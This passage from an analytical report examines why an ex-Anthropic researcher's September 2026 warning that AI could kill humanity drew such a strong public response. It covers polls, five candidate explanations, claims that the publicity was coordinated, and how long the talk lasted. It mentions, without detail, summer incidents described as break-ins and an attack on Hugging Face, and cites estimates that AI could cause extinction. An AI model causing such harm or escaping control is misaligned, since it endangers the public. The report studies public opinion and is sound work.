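The poll can't show how much the warnings changed people's minds, because Public First did not ask the same people beforehand. CNN reported that by early September, 64% of Americans already thought AI was somewhat or very likely to become powerful enough to threaten human survival. The two questions are too different to compare precisely, but the results don't suggest a large rise in belief. If belief barely moved, the news mainly made people readier to voice a worry they already had. Pluralistic ignorance would explain this, since people who had thought they were alone in their worry could suddenly see that others shared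 it.

LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports that almost one in four British adults told the polling company Opinium they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of the warnings. Most of them had only cut down. Among people aged 18 to 34, about a third said they had stopped or cut down. On policy, 69% wanted more regulation, 37% wanted a pause in developing the most powerful systems until safeguards improve, and 18% wanted development to stop altogether.

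People are poor judges of why they changed a habit, and some may have given a respectable reason for changing how they used a chatbot they never liked much. But giving up a chatbot may still lead to conversation, because the person may have to explain the decision to colleagues who still use one. Neither poll published figures on conversation, so the evidence that people talked more comes from reporters' examples.

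### Five explanations for one week

Campaigners want to know why this warning spread when others hadn't. There are at least five possible explanations, and each leads to a prediction about more than that week.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| An insider spoke at a cost | Other costly resignations should also start conversations |
| It was a personal story | People should retell what Coxon did, and warnings without a story should spread less |
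| It used plain words and a single number | People should repeat the blunt sentence and the 10%, and equally blunt warnings should have spread earlier |
| Real incidents had made it believable | Talk should have risen when companies disclosed the break-ins |
| There was an enormous amount of coverage | Any warning with as much coverage should do as well, and talk should fall when coverage does |

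Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon quit two months before he would have owned his Anthropic shares, although he still holds shares in OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic shares may have made him more believable, but his posts already had more than 115 million views when Axios published this, so early readers knew only that he had quit.

Several researchers had publicly resigned from AI companies with similar warnings over the past few years (Fortune, 2026), but none of these departures had an effect comparable to Coxon's. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, had left Anthropic with a letter warning that the world was "in peril". Joe Benton, who had been on the same British school mathematics team as Coxon, left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, Benton later wrote on X that "we may not survive this".

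According to Fortune, the new development in September was that two people who still worked at Anthropic publicly supported some of what Coxon had written. Axios reported that the warning became "vastly more explosive" when Hubinger replied. Hubinger had not given up a job or shares, which counts against the idea that sacrifice was essential. The agreement between Coxon, who had left, and Hubinger, who had stayed, may have mattered more than either person's motives.

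Coxon's posts contain little story. They mostly describe how two companies were behaving, and details of his life, such as his medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached the public later. But "a man quit his job because he thinks it could kill us" is a complete story in one sentence. The mother who texted Tom's Guide's writer wanted to know the researcher's reasons, as a listener does after hearing a story.

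Plain wording seems to have influenced what people repeated. Some of Coxon's posts were hard to follow, including one that asked researchers whether they wanted to start a "superintelligent RL run" (RL is reinforcement learning, a method of training AI with rewards). According to IBTimes Australia, the sentence that spread was the one about extinction. But the full title of Soares's book, which ends "Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All", was just as blunt a year earlier.

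The number wasn't new either. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates of around 20% from Elon Musk and 99.99% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Geoffrey Hinton, who has also given a figure, told CNN that anyone who does so is "just making a wild guess". Hubinger's figure was also close to the public's median guess in AI Impacts' polls, so it probably shocked people because of who gave it.

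Listeners also interpret percentages differently than researchers do. Inside an AI company, as Axios explains, 10% can be shorthand for great uncertainty, while a passenger told that a new aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of disaster would refuse to board. People can easily repeat such a number, but it is hard to defend. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who objects that scientific claims have to be open to disproof. A friend who asks "ten per cent based on what?" is objecting on much the same grounds.

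The summer's incidents are a strong candidate explanation because they were recent. The AI newsletter Obsolete says that Coxon's message broke through as nothing had before, and places it in a long run of news that began with the attack on Hugging Face. Coxon pointed to the attack himself, but most people in the focus groups that Engagious held in August had not heard of it. Incidents that few people knew about can't have directly prepared the public for his warning, but they may have prepared reporters and politicians, who then gave it more attention.

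The remaining explanation is the amount of coverage. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) counted 142 million views of Coxon's posts within about 36 hours. Jimmy Kimmel discussed the warning on late-night television, and the singer Sheryl Crow and the actor Matt Damon joined in. One of the Miami minister's colleagues said the subject felt different because "it's everywhere in the press now". When people have all seen the same news, they can discuss it without explaining it first, which was also the advantage of *The Day After*. But coverage partly results from talk, since editors return to subjects that interest their readers. Coverage also doesn't explain why editors and readers picked this warning.

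Earlier warnings had less effect, but they don't show which ingredient of Coxon's warning made the difference, because each differed from it in several ways at once. The 2023 statement on extinction had famous signatories and plain words, but no number, resignation or recent break-ins. Soares's book had plain words and a long argument, and *The AI Doc* had a personal story. By September 2026 the models were also more capable, and people were already angry about data centres and jobs. The ingredients may have worked only in combination.

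Chance is a sixth possibility. People who worry about AI have published warnings for years, and one of those warnings would have spread furthest even if all had been equally persuasive. Anyone who then examined it would find features that seemed to explain its success. Even if the surge was luck, it casts doubt on the 2025 argument that extinction can't hold the public's attention, because it is a clear exception.

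An experiment could separate some of the explanations. Researchers could write eight versions of a short post, varying whether the author has just quit, whether the post gives a number and whether it mentions a real break-in. A week later, they could ask readers whether they had told anyone about it. Half of all readers would see each feature, so by Lehr's formula about 2,200 people would be enough to detect whether any one feature raised the share who told someone from 20% to 25%. The experiment could not reproduce a week in which everybody else had read the post too.

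### Did somebody plan it?

Critics soon argued that the resignation was a publicity campaign. *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026), from the conservative news site Townhall, gives the main evidence. Three well-known advocates of AI regulation shared Coxon's announcement within 15 minutes, although his account had been almost inactive. In 2022 he had received a scholarship of about $20,000 from a foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, who funds work on AI risk and has invested in Anthropic. According to Amuse on X, the White House AI adviser David Sacks argued that an existing network of advocates had brought the warning to the public.

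The AI researcher Ben Goertzel makes a similar case in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He argues that Coxon feared AI before he worked at an AI company and timed his exit for maximum effect, but Goertzel also thinks the fear is heartfelt.

Coxon told the Journal he had consulted people who had left AI companies for similar reasons, but that the decision was his own. The outcry surprised him, and he said such a response "is not the sort of thing anyone can manufacture". When the Fox News presenter Bret Baier asked whether he had worked with any third parties, he answered, "Not at all."

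The technology publication Pirate Wires challenged that answer on September 24. It reported that a communications firm with clients in AI safety had been working with Coxon on media appearances, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*. Pirate Wires cited two people familiar with the matter and an email in which the firm tried to arrange an interview for him on September 9. Neither Coxon nor the firm immediately replied to its questions.

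If the report is right, "Not at all" was at best misleading. But an email sent the day after the resignation doesn't show that the firm planned it, and it is ordinary for an employee to give a newspaper an interview before quitting. The early shares probably gave the posts a quick start, but they can't explain more than 100 million views in a day, because much the same advocates had promoted earlier warnings with far less success. Coordination also has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

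In the Politico poll, about half of Americans believed that AI leaders who warn of extinction mean it, while 26% thought such warnings were marketing. Someone who repeats Coxon's warning at work may therefore have to defend his motives before anyone discusses his argument.

### Did the talk last?

Interest in the posts fell quickly. They passed 123 million views within a day, according to Amuse on X, and Tom's Guide counted 164.8 million later that week. Around September 24 the reported total was more than 170 million. If the total was close to that figure, the posts gained only five or six million views in roughly the two weeks after Tom's Guide's count. Posts on X usually fade within days, though, and people can keep discussing a warning long after they stop looking it up.

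Coxon appeared on *The Daily Show* on October 5, and a columnist in Memphis Magazine's *Anti-Artificial* called it "the most horrifying conversation I've ever witnessed", mainly because Coxon was so calm. The appearance and the column are signs of continuing coverage and one viewer's alarm. Researchers could check whether ordinary curiosity lasted by using Wikipedia's daily readership counts to see if traffic to the article settled above its old level. Pollsters would have to ask people every month whether they had discussed AI risk, and with whom, to learn about conversation.

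People can also stay worried about AI but stop talking about it. In *Wait, Wait, Don't Tell Me*, a newspaper-style personal column, Oliver imagines a morning when AI has shut down the power grid. She plans to store enough food and water for her grown-up children too, but quietly, so her family won't think she is overreacting.
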